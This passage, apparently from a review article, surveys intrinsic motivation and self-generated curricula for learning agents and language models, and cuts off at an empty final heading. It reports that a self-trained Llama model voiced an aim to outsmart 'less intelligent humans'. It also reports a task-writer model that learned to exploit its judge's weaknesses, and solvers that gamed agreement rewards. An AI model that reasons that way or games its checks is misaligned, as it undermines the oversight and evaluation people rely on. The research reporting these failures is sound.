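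They compared four ways of choosing goals over 500,000 episodes, with eight runs each:

- uniform choice
- learning progress from a separate record for each goal
- learning progress from expert groups, with all impossible goals in one group
- MAGELLAN

Two other methods, which pause training to test the agent, were too expensive for this comparison.

MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90% success in all four categories: grasping, plants, herbivores and carnivores. The agent with expert groups learned faster. It made its random choices among five groups, so only one in five fell on impossible goals, compared with four in five of MAGELLAN's. Its more basic advantage was that someone had already told it which goals were impossible.

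The researchers then measured how far each method's predicted success rate was from the true rate on goals the agent had not seen in training. The errors below are averages over the training run.

| Unseen goals | MAGELLAN | Separate records | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

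With separate records, the agent predicts zero for any new goal. Its predictions for carnivores were perfect only by accident, because it never learned to grow them. MAGELLAN and the expert groups both overestimated how well their agents would handle new carnivore goals.

MAGELLAN seems to have learned something about why goals fail. After training, its internal representations grouped impossible goals by the missing object, so goals that lacked water were close together. Learning this required training the language model itself. The agent got no further than growing plants when the researchers trained only the small network on top of the predictor's language model, but it progressed to growing herbivores when the predictor and the policy shared the same trained parameters.

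In another test, they replaced every goal with an unseen one partway through training. If the agent was learning to grow carnivores at the time, MAGELLAN transferred what it had learned to the similar new goals, and training continued about as well as with expert-defined groups. If the agent wasn't making progress on any goal, MAGELLAN had nothing to transfer, and the expert-defined groups found the next learnable goals sooner. Choosing goals uniformly at random made the agent worse on average, apparently because practising so many impossible goals destabilised it.

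These results come from one small model in a world designed to have families of related goals, and the researchers advise against extending them to real-world learning. MAGELLAN also only selects goals from the 25,000 combinations that existed before training began, so the agent never wrote its own goals.

### Questions that end when answered

Learning progress assumes that the agent will try a goal many times, but much of human curiosity is about questions that need to be answered only once. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) calls this *specific curiosity*, the desire for a particular piece of information. Psychologists contrast it with diversive curiosity, the desire for stimulation or relief from boredom. The distinction goes back to Daniel Berlyne's work in 1960.

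Specific curiosity needs a known unknown. A reader who comes across a dark splash on a white wall in a detective novel can wonder how it got there because they already know what walls and fluids are. They need to understand the question well enough to recognise an answer, even if they have no idea what the answer is. Their curiosity stops once they have the answer.

For example, the robot might not know whether the door still needs the key. It can find out by trying the door once without the key. A count bonus would still reward the robot for repeating the attempt, though a little less each time, because the bonus doesn't take into account whether the question has been answered. Learning progress does not fit well either, since a single answer has no success rate.

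Ady and colleagues also distinguish the place where a learner becomes curious from the place where it finds the answer. Someone who has enjoyed a novel returns to the bookshop, where new questions can arise, instead of buying the same book again. An agent simply rewarded for finding answers could return to the old book. Specific curiosity has five properties: it has a specific target, ends when satisfied, is temporary, leads the learner to seek out situations that provoke it, and supports coherent learning over the long term. The researchers built an agent with three of these properties and tested it in a simple grid. It pursued each target directly and gradually came to favour the locations where its curiosity arose. The test shows that these three properties can work together in one agent, but the grid supplied both the curiosity-inducing places and their targets.

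### Comparisons with fish and flies

*Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) examines whether any of these rewards resembles animal curiosity, using data from an earlier experiment on larval zebrafish. Each fish had its head fixed in place while a moving pattern gave it the impression of drifting backwards. The fish swam, but this had no effect on the pattern. After a while it gave up, and later it tried again.

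The researchers trained a simulated swimmer with several intrinsic rewards and no external task. Rewards for prediction error, for disagreement among models and for progress in prediction all led to constant swimming or constant rest. The paper attributes this to rewards that fade as the agent's model improves and there is less left to learn from any behaviour, so nothing keeps the agent alternating between swimming and resting.

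Their own reward, 3M-Progress, compares two models. The agent learns the first while swimming freely, and the researchers then freeze it. It learns the second in the new situation with its head fixed. The mismatch $\epsilon_t$ is the squared difference between their predictions, and the reward is its distance from a running average:

$$r_t = \left| \hat{\epsilon}_t - \epsilon_t \right|$$

Suppose futile swimming gives a mismatch of 4, because the old model predicts movement, and resting gives 0. While the agent swims, the average mismatch climbs towards 4 and the reward fades. Stopping then gives a reward of nearly 4, which fades as the average falls, and swimming becomes rewarding again. Because the old model never changes, learning does not remove the difference in mismatch between the two activities.

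With this reward, the agent switched between swimming and resting much as the fish did. Its network also matched recordings of about 130,000 neurons and 130,000 astrocytes, which are non-neuronal brain cells. The researchers paired each recorded cell with the most similar unit in the network, and the agent accounted for nearly all the variation a model could be expected to explain.

The match with the brain data is easier to achieve than it sounds. Hadi notes in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, a write-up of a seminar on the work, that two dimensions capture nearly all the variation in the fish's brain activity during this behaviour. An agent driven by prediction error predicted about 60% of the neural variation even though it behaved quite unlike a fish. Design choices also partly explain the behavioural match. The researchers chose the absolute value to encourage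 switching, added a penalty for movement, and trained the first model on a task with a reward for swimming to a target.

In a follow-up on fruit flies, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated fly with each of 20 intrinsic rewards. A different reward, DIAYN, matched real flies best overall. It gives the agent a random skill number, then rewards varied actions and behaviour from which a second network can guess that number. The researchers could predict the direction of a real fly's turn 66.5% of the time from its brain activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier, compared with 60.5% from its movements alone. For the DIAYN agent, the figures were 82.1% and 74.7%. The agent was more predictable than the flies, but the ratio of the two figures was about 1.10 in both cases. The agent's bias towards left or right turns also varied between skills,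 much as it does between individual flies. Nine of the 20 rewards produced agents that never turned or turned only one way.

The methods listed in the fly study include progress in prediction but not 3M-Progress, so the two studies do not settle which reward is the better general model. Neither study tested learning progress over explicit goals. The evidence that living learners use it comes from people. Gaven and colleagues cite several experiments in which people free to choose among activities used their own learning progress to decide what to practise.

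### Learnable but pointless goals

Learning progress measures whether the agent's success is changing, not whether the skill is worth having. The robot could practise arriving at cell (4,3) on exactly its seventeenth move, then on its eighteenth, and so on. Each of these goals is learnable and would show real progress for a time. If the goal space contained enough of them, they could take up most of the robot's practice and leave little for the door. Better estimates of competence would not fix this, because the estimates would already be correct.

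Progress in prediction has a similar gap. A robot could learn to predict a long, repeating film on television without gaining any control over its environment. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a position paper that makes progress in prediction an agent's central drive, proposes that such progress will usually bring greater control as well. The paper accepts that this could fail, and it counts better prediction with no gain in control on important tasks as evidence against the proposal.

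In most of the systems above, the designer limits the problem by choosing a goal space with few pointless goals. Other researchers have asked a language model to judge which learnable goals are interesting.

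## Generating new tasks with a second learner or a language model

MAGELLAN chose from a fixed list of goals, and GoalGAN could invent only new positions for a robot to reach. To generate tasks outside the existing goal space, some researchers train a *task proposer*, a learner whose reward depends on how well another learner, the solver, performs on the proposed tasks. Others give a ready-made language model a record of past tasks and ask it for the next one, without training it further.

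### Setting a task by doing it

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) put two learners in control of the same body. The proposer acts first and ends its turn with a stop action. In one version, the world then resets and the solver must reach the state where the proposer stopped. In the other, meant for worlds where actions are reversible, the solver must put everything back as it was. The proposer sets the task through its actions rather than describing it in words or coordinates, so the designer doesn't have to list the possible goals in advance.

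The paper calls the proposer Alice and the solver Bob, hence the subscripts in their rewards:

$$R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A), \qquad R_B = -\gamma\, t_B$$

Here $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the numbers of steps that the proposer and the solver take, and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor, not the discount factor. If the solver runs out of time, $t_B$ equals the time limit minus $t_A$.

Suppose the two learners share the grid that contains the key, with a limit of 80 steps and $\gamma = 0.1$. The proposer walks four moves to the key, carries it four moves back to the start and stops, which takes nine steps counting the stop. The world then resets, and the solver has to end up at the start holding the key.

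| What happens | $t_A$ | $t_B$ | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solver wanders but succeeds | 9 | 29 | 2.0 | −2.9 |
| The solver takes the shortest route | 9 | 8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| The solver fails | 9 | 71 | 6.2 | −7.1 |
| The solver fails, but the proposer wasted 30 steps first | 39 | 41 | 0.2 | −4.1 |

The proposer can't set an impossible task, even though it gets the most reward when the solver fails, because it has to carry out the task itself. After the reset, the solver starts from the same state, so the same eight moves would work again. An impossible goal like IMAGINE's "grow red lamp" could never come up. The proposer also has a reason to keep tasks short, since its own steps reduce its reward. Its best strategy is to find the simplest task that the solver can't yet do. Once the solver has learned that task, the proposer has to find another.

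This protection doesn't work in every world. If the proposer succeeds by luck, the solver may not be able to repeat the result. In the version where the solver has to undo what the proposer did, the proposer could easily smash a vase that the solver could never restore. The researchers therefore limit the method to worlds that can be reset or are nearly reversible.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that these rewards lead to complete mastery in small worlds without chance. Suppose neither learner can do better unless the other changes. The proposer must be earning nothing, because a positive reward would mean that the solver was slower on some task and could improve by copying the proposer. The solver must also know the fastest route between any two states. Otherwise the proposer could take the fastest route itself, set that as a task and earn a reward. The argument doesn't show that training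 ever reaches this point. The GoalGAN paper suggested that the scheme was inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues reply that this analysis relied on a sudden jump in the solver's policy, which they consider unlikely in practice.

In the experiments, the tasks got harder in a sensible order. One maze had a light switch, a key switch and a door. The proposer's early tasks involved none of these objects, and later ones involved one, then two, then all three. A proposer that moved at random never used more than one. After this practice, the solver learned to reach a flag behind the door in far fewer attempts than an agent trained on the flag alone, not counting the practice itself. In other tests, the method did about as well as leading exploration bonuses.

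The benefit depended on how closely the practice resembled the later task. The flag task always began in the dark. When only 30% of practice episodes began in the dark, a solver that had to copy the proposer did poorly because it had seldom needed to turn the light on, while one that had to undo the proposer's changes did well because it had often turned the light back on. The rewards don't steer the proposer towards tasks that will be useful later. Other researchers have since used the same idea for robots that propose their own practice.

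### Absolute Zero

Language models have become much better at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. People usually have to collect those problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single language model both write and solve the problems, using a different prompt for each role.

Every problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees some of these and has to supply the rest.

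| Kind of task | What the solver sees | What it supplies | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | Output | Compares it with the real output |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input | Runs the program on it and compares the outputs |
| Induction | Half of a set of input-output pairs, with a short description | A program | Runs it on the hidden pairs |

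In the abduction task, if the program squares a number and the output is 9, the solver can answer either 3 or −3, because Python only checks that the program returns 9.

To propose a deduction or abduction task, the model reads a few earlier examples and is told to write something different. It then writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the answer. The system keeps the task only if the program runs without error, uses no software packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output when run twice. For an induction task, the model takes a stored program and writes new inputs and a description, and Python computes the outputs. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

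The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate $\bar{r}$ over several attempts at the task:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer earns a reward of 0.125 if the solver gets seven of eight attempts right, and 0.875 if it gets one right. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for the hardest tasks that the solver can do at all, although the paper describes it as favouring moderate difficulty. Wrong answers from the solver and proposals that fail validation earn negative rewards.

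As in asymmetric self-play, a deduction or abduction task always has an answer, because the proposer supplied the program and the input. The solver may still be unable to find it, for example if the program scrambles its input in a way that nobody can reverse. In that case, Absolute Zero gives the proposer no reward, whereas asymmetric self-play would give it the largest reward.

The researchers describe the aim as maximising learning progress, but this reward measures only how difficult a task currently is. A task that depends on luck can therefore keep producing reward, like the television-pixel goal. For example, if a program does a calculation too long for the model to follow and ends with "true" or "false", the solver has to guess, and the proposer can receive about 0.5 each time.

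The researchers tested their models on three programming benchmarks and six in mathematics, none of which appeared in training. Training raised the average programming score of a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 specialised in code from 56.6 to 61.6, and its average mathematics score from 23.9 to 39.1. Its overall score was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best similar model trained on problems that people had collected, which used 57,000 of them. This lead is small, and two of the mathematics tests have only 30 questions each, so one more correct answer on either would raise the overall score by about 0.3. The gain in mathematics is more impressive, because the model practised only on code. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

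The trained proposer's contribution is less clear. With the general version of the 7-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the overall score from 39.8 to 46.8. When the researchers trained only the solver and left the model to write tasks from the prompt, the score rose to 45.4, four-fifths of the gain. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison on the code model. Training the proposer with Absolute Zero's reward gave 56.9 on programming, compared with 55.0 without it, but made little difference on mathematics (47.7 with it and 48.0 without). The version without proposer training was run only once, so these differences are uncertain. Still, both experiments suggest that most of the benefit comes from a pretrained model's ability to write reasonable problems when asked.

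"Zero data" therefore refers only to this stage of training. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and people chose the three kinds of task. Zhao and colleagues found some worrying reasoning in a Llama model trained this way, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They concluded that a system that writes its own tasks still needs oversight.

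### Replacing the executor with a vote or a judge

Python can check a program's output but not the answer to a mathematics question written in ordinary language. R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaced the executor with a vote. It starts with two copies of one model, a challenger and a solver, and trains each in turn while the other stays frozen, as *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the correct one for training. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts that gave that answer, the challenger's main reward, according to *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), is

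$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

so it is highest when half of the solver's answers agree. R-Zero also penalises repeated questions.

*Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote with a judge. Its method, Agentic Self-Learning, trains one language model to answer questions with a search tool by giving it three roles. As task writer, the model produces a question and a reference answer. As judge, it checks the pair several times, and the system keeps the question only if the average verdict is above a threshold. As solver, it attempts the question several times, and the judge marks each attempt right or wrong. The task writer's reward is the entropy of those marks, which is highest when half of them are right. If more than half are right, the system next prompts the task writer for a harder question, and otherwise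 for an easier one.

The three rewards favour different tasks. In this comparison, the entropy is in bits, and R-Zero's repetition penalty is left out.

| Share of attempts counted as correct | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Agentic Self-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Correct" means something different in each column. In Absolute Zero, it means the answer passed a test in Python. In R-Zero, it means the answer matched the one the solver gave most often, and in Agentic Self-Learning, it means the same model, used as a judge, graded the answer as correct.

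Sun and colleagues report that their method kept improving from round to round, while Absolute Zero and R-Zero improved early and then stalled. They compared the methods on search questions, the kind of task they designed their own method for.

### Rewarding tasks for what they teach

Two tasks with the same success rate can teach very different things. *CompassPlay* addresses this by estimating how much each proposed task would help with a set of reference problems. Let $g$ be the gradient of the solver's error on the proposed task, which determines how a small training step would change the network's parameters. Let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the same quantity for the reference problems, and $L_{\text{ref}}$ the solver's error on them. A training step of size $\eta$ on the proposed task lowers that error by approximately

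$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) \approx \eta\, \langle g, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle$$

The right-hand side is large when both steps would push the parameters in the same direction. It also grows with the size of $g$, so the method uses the cosine of the angle between the two gradients as the proposer's reward. This reward predicts learning progress, whereas CURIOUS uses records of past success. An earlier method, SOAR, measured the gain directly by training a copy of the solver on the proposed tasks. In the *CompassPlay* comparison, 20 steps of a reimplemented SOAR took more computing time than 200 steps of the new method.

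With 32 mathematics problems as the reference set, *CompassPlay* scored 1.5 points higher on programming and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than a version using Absolute Zero's reward. The mathematics result varied a good deal between its three runs. The two versions differed only in the proposer's reward, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons among the successors of 2026. But people chose the reference problems and wrote their solutions, so the method works better partly because people specified what the practice should improve.

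*Explorer-Zero* (2026) returns to the idea of setting a task by doing it. Its proposer explores a software environment and carries out each task it proposes, which provides a reference outcome. The solver then earns rewards for completing parts of the task as well as for finishing it. On AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, the paper reports scores 6.2 points higher than other self-play methods with a 4-billion-parameter model and 7.7 points higher with a 30-billion-parameter one. *CompassPlay* and *Explorer-Zero* use different models and tests, so their gains do not show which method is stronger.

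### Asking a language model for the next task

If prompting accounts for much of a trained proposer's value, a designer could leave the proposer untrained. Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues released in 2023, did this in the video game *Minecraft*. The language model GPT-4 read a description of the agent's belongings, surroundings, and past successes and failures, and suggested the next task. It also wrote a program to carry out each task, and a separate call to GPT-4 judged whether the program had worked. Successful programs went into a library for later use. GPT-4 didn't change, so everything the agent learned was in the library and the record of past tasks. The world was always *Minecraft*, with the rules its developers had written.

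Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had the language model write the world as well. Their system repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a past task at random from an archive of successes and failures, and retrieves the most similar ones.
2. A language model reads these tasks and describes a new one that should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
3. A language model writes the new environment in Python, including the objects, the reward and a separate check for success. If the code fails to run, the model gets the error message and up to five tries to fix it.
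4. A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting.
5. A simulated robot trains on the task by reinforcement learning, starting from the policy it learned for the most similar task it has solved.
6. If the robot succeeds, the task goes into the archive. If it fails, the language model revises the environment, and after a set number of attempts the task goes into the archive as a failure.

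The reward and the success check are separate because they have different purposes. For the task "run forward", a reward for speed helps the robot learn, while the check only determines whether it has run far enough. The check doesn't affect training, so the robot has less opportunity to learn to exploit it.

The filter for interest comes from an earlier system, *OMNI* (2023), and is meant to screen out goals that are learnable but pointless. Faldor and colleagues used a language model to judge interest because earlier attempts to define it with a formula had gone wrong once a system optimised for that formula.

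In one run with training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the filter rejected 1. After the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the language model proposed a bridge with both, which the robot also learned to cross. When the robot failed an obstacle course, the language model wrote one with fewer obstacles. After it failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. The language model thus adapted its tasks to the robot without being rewarded for it.

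### Task collapse

Training a proposer and a solver together can destroy skills that the model had at the start. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Survive or Collapse*, using a system like Absolute Zero in which a 4-billion-parameter model practised predicting the output of Python programs. They varied the rewards and the gate, a filter that admits a proposed program to training only if it runs and gives the same output twice.

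The untrained model got about 14% of the test problems right. With the gate, trained models reached 67% to 71%, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with its own other answers. Without the gate, every version fell below 1%, including those that rewarded the solver for matching the executor's answer.

The solvers failed in two ways. Solvers rewarded for agreement could earn the reward most easily by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, they agreed with themselves almost perfectly and were almost always wrong. When the reward was for matching Python's answer, the training data filled up with programs whose output could vary between runs, so the reward carried little information. The researchers confirmed this by repeating the experiment in a tiny language where every program has only one output. Without the gate, solvers rewarded for correct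 answers then stayed near their starting level, while those rewarded for agreement still got worse.

When the solver was rewarded for agreement and there was no gate, it collapsed sooner if the proposer had access to the true answers. Pu and colleagues think this happened because the proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared answer.

Small failures in the gate were hard to notice. When it let through 5% of the faulty programs, the solver's agreement with itself began to drift away from its real accuracy in training, but its test score barely changed. The score was still 65% when the gate let through 20% of the faulty programs, but only 0.4% when it let through 40%. Even then, an overall average that included other kinds of problem looked normal.

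OMNI-EPIC avoids this kind of collapse because it never retrains the language model that writes the tasks. Errors in its archive can still affect later tasks, since the model builds harder tasks on recorded successes. There is little evidence about long-term behavior, because the runs with real training were short, and in the longer run of 200 tasks the researchers assumed that the robot could learn every task.

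### Narrow diversity

A proposer can also stay stable but produce few usable new tasks. Late in training with the strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposals in Pu and colleagues' system qualified for the training pool. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved slowly by replaying old tasks until about step 440, and then stopped improving. Loosening the gate did not help. The researchers suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside the system.

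Repetition is hard to measure. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that a system that penalises repetition only within the current batch can return to the same questions in later rounds, and can also use different words for questions that need the same reasoning. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that R-Zero's proposer stagnated early in training and that standard measures of variety in wording did not detect this.

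The proposer's reward can make this worse. In a second experiment, *CompassPlay* trained a proposer to write theorems. It showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved, and rewarded it more if the new theorem's proof would train the solver in the same direction as the old one. The easiest way to match that direction was to write the same theorem again. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies of the original, and many differed only in variable names. With Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, the share had fallen below 1% by round 40. *CompassPlay* suppressed the copying by multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording had changed, but *R-Diverse* shows that new wording doesn't guarantee a new problem.

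Language models also tend towards sameness for reasons other than these rewards. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that long conversations between language models drift into similar states whatever the topic. An archive seems to partly counteract this. When Faldor and colleagues removed the archive from OMNI-EPIC, or the filter and the request for interesting tasks, the tasks were significantly less varied. They measured variety by converting each task's description and code into a point on a grid and counting the occupied squares. This method could count two versions of the same challenge as different if their code differed enough.

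### Unreliable checkers

Python checks answers reliably, but it limits Absolute Zero to problems with an output that a program can test. Systems that go beyond such problems have to accept more mistakes. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) compared majority votes with answers computed by a program, using questions that a model had generated about videos. The vote was wrong on 57% of questions for a 4-billion-parameter model and 48% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Keeping only unanimous answers would not solve the problem, because all eight of the smaller model's attempts agreed on the same wrong answer in 21% of cases. R-Zero's error rate in mathematics may be quite different, since these questions were about videos.

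A trained proposer can learn to exploit a checker's mistakes. When Sun and colleagues stopped updating the judge in Agentic Self-Learning, the task writer learned to produce questions that exploited the judge's weaknesses, and the solver stopped improving. Continuing to train the judge reduced the problem, and adding a small amount of real verification data late in training raised the performance ceiling further. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) similarly added human data to R-Zero, giving the challenger human examples and mixing human problems into the solver's practice.

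In OMNI-EPIC, a language model writes a new automatic success check for every task. Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge whether the robot had succeeded, and their verdicts matched the automatic checks 72.7% of the time. If people were usually right, roughly a quarter of the archive's labels are wrong. The model that proposes tasks gets no reward for exploiting these errors, but they may lead it to build a harder task on a skill the robot never learned, or to avoid a skill the robot has.

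### Where the interest comes from

In asymmetric self-play, the proposer's reward depends only on how fast the two learners are. Nothing in it favors keys over lights, and the proposer has no human text from which to learn that keys matter more. Absolute Zero's reward depends on the solver's success rate, so it doesn't favor important tasks either. Both are intrinsic rewards that measure difficulty, and a hard task can be pointless. When Absolute Zero's proposer writes a sensible problem, such as finding the area of a triangle, the cause is probably the human code in its pretraining more than the reward.

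OMNI-EPIC describes its standard for interesting tasks as a human one, which the language model learned from human writing. The robot doesn't judge the tasks. Its successes and failures affect which tasks the language model classifies as learnable, and the archive affects which ones it classifies as new, but the robot's experience doesn't retrain the model that assesses whether a new task is worthwhile.

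Using a language model's standard for which tasks are interesting can still help. Removing that standard reduced the variety of tasks and the number of new tasks that were both solved and interesting. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers also used a language model to decide which tasks counted as interesting in the evaluation, and tasks selected with one language model will tend to score well with a similar one.

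People also learn many of their interests from others, so interests an agent has borrowed can still be its own. It would matter more if the agent's experience could never change them. Faldor and colleagues suggest that a growing archive could lead the language model to ideas well outside its human training data, but they leave this question for future work.

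## Play in people, simulated agents and robots

People often set themselves tasks that serve no practical need. Gareth Wild, for example, set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) uses him to show how much human goals can differ from the target positions and game scores that researchers usually give learning agents.

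Psychologists have explained such play either as an efficient way to gather information or as spending needless effort on arbitrary problems.

### Two accounts of human play

On the first account, children play with whatever they still have something to learn from. In *Serious Fun* (2007), Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz showed preschool children a box with two levers that made toys pop up. Some children saw the levers work one at a time. Others saw someone press both at once, so they couldn't tell which lever controlled which toy. When a new box arrived, the first group tended to turn to it, while the second group kept playing with the old one. An agent rewarded for gaining information would make much the same choice.

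The best-known version of the second account comes from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who in 1978 described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, choose to hit the ball into the hole with a club when they could carry it there.

Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz tested this idea with four- and five-year-olds in *Not Playing by the Rules* (2023). Children who watched someone act inefficiently for no apparent reason inferred that the person was playing. In other experiments, children fetched or searched for objects efficiently when they simply needed them, but put in extra effort when the same kind of task was a game. The search experiments are harder for the first account to explain, since a child who wants information should look for it efficiently. Chu and Schulz suggest that the habit of putting in extra effort may still help learning in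 the long run. *Fun Isn't Easy* (2025) adds that children adjust the difficulty of a task differently when playing for fun than when playing to win.

Most of the curiosity rewards in earlier sections fit the first account. The second requires an agent to adopt a rule that makes its own task harder, which a reward for success normally discourages.

### Games from a virtual bedroom

Davidson and colleagues collected goals that people invented for play. They recruited participants online and let them explore a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks, a bin and furniture. Each participant wrote down a game for one player, using only what was in the room, with a way of keeping score. They could try the game and revise it. They received $10, and another $2 if the game met the conditions, so they were inventing games partly for money. After removing duplicates, unclear descriptions and a few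 games that broke the rules or were too complex, the researchers had 98 games.

The researchers translated each game by hand into a small programming language. Every program has a section that describes the play and a section that scores it. It can also include instructions for setting up the room and a condition that ends the game. A separate program, the interpreter, reads a recording of someone's actions and works out the score. This is why the researchers call the games "reward-producing programs".

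People wrote games about throwing balls and stacking blocks. A few wrote games about throwing blocks, but nobody wrote one about stacking balls. The researchers counted 126 different fragments in the games' programs, ignoring which objects each one mentioned. The five most common fragments made up 47.5% of all uses, while half of the 126 appeared only once. People seem to have built unusual games largely from familiar parts.

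A hand translation can miss what the inventor meant, so the researchers checked the programs by running them on recordings of the participants' actions. Of the 98 participants, 86 satisfied at least one part of their own game, and 56 satisfied every part. The rest may have failed at the game or chosen not to play it, so the check supports the translations but doesn't confirm each one.

### One game as a program

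In one rule from the collection, the player stands on a rug and throws a ball into a bin. A simplified version looks like this, with a scoring line added for illustration:

```
for some ball and some bin:
    first    the player is on the rug, holding the ball
    then     the ball is moving and nobody is holding it
    finally  the ball is at rest inside the bin
score: 1 point for each completed sequence
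```

The interpreter goes through the recording moment by moment and keeps track of how much of the sequence the player has completed.

| What the player does | What the interpreter finds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stands on the rug with the ball | First condition met | 0 |
| Throws the ball | Second condition met | 0 |
| Watches it settle in the bin | Sequence complete | 1 |
| Walks over, takes the ball out and drops it back in | First condition not met, because the player is off the rug | 1 |

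The ball ends up in the bin both times, but only the throw from the rug scores, so a goal defined as a target state could not distinguish the two cases.

The rug is also an unnecessary obstacle in Suits's sense. If the player didn't have to throw from it, they could score by standing next to the bin and dropping the ball in. The program specifies this restriction exactly, but not why anyone would accept it. A reinforcement-learning agent trained on the score would throw from the rug because nothing else earns reward.

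### Generating new games

The researchers then built a generator for new games. It first needed a measure of how much a program resembles a game that a person would invent. They described each program $g$ with a list of 89 features, $\phi(g)$, such as its length, whether it contains redundant conditions, and whether anyone in the recordings had ever done what it asks. The measure, which they call fitness, is a weighted sum:

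$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \phi(g)$$

To learn the weights $\theta$, they made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by deleting part of the program and regrowing it at random. Training then minimised

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f(g^+)}}{e^{f(g^+)} + \sum_k e^{f(g_k^-)}}$$

where $g^+$ is a human game and the $g_k^-$ are damaged ones. With a single damaged copy, the loss is 0.69 when the two programs have equal fitness and 0.05 when the human game is ahead by 3. Fitness therefore measures how far a program looks like an intact human game. It contains no term for fun.

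The search for new games used an archive of 2,000 slots, each for a different mix of features, such as two throwing rules and no setup. It worked in four steps:

1. Fill some slots with programs generated at random from the grammar.
2. Pick a program from the archive and change it, for example by swapping a part with another program.
3. Work out the new program's slot and its fitness.
4. Keep the new program if the slot is empty or if it is fitter than the current occupant.

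Because programs compete only within a slot, a good ball game can't replace a block-building game. The 98 human games occupied only 47 of the slots, so most of the archive had no human example. By the end, 1,889 of the 2,000 generated games had higher fitness than the least fit human game.

Physical common sense made a large difference. The test was whether people, in recordings of what they had done, had ever satisfied each part of the generated games. Removing the two features that compared a game with those recordings lowered the share of games that passed from 76% to 29%.

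### How people rated the games

A second group of 100 people each rated nine games without knowing where they came from, which gave 892 usable ratings. Some generated games came from the same slots as human games, and others came from slots with no human example. These are the average scores out of 5:

| Rating | Human games | Generated, slot with a human game | Generated, slot without one |
|---|---|---|---|
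| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

The differences between the first two columns were not statistically significant. Simple copying doesn't seem to explain this, since only 7 of the 30 such pairs the researchers compared shared more than half of the recorded behaviour that satisfied them. The generated games in the last column were clearly harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. Many combined sensible parts that had little to do with each other, such as throwing golf balls and arranging blocks.

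The ratings are better evidence of how closely the games resemble human ones than of how fun they are. Even the human games averaged below 3, the score for "moderately fun", and raters judged written descriptions without playing. The raters also agreed little with one another. The language model GPT-4 had rewritten every description, including the human ones, which may have hidden differences in style. The researchers dropped the ten least fit games from the last group after seeing that their fitness was far below the rest, so that group's ratings probably overstate the generator's quality.

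Games with higher fitness tended to be rated more fun but less creative. The fittest were mostly simple throwing games, the most common kind in the human collection. One generated game was a valid program with a strange goal. It gave points for throwing balls but took points away when they landed in the bin.

The system can produce plausible playful goals, but it has no agent that pursues them. Davidson and colleagues suggest that future versions could combine fitness with curiosity, novelty or learning progress. They also doubt that every goal fits this format, and give "I want to do well in school" as a difficult case.

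### Thirty hours on an island

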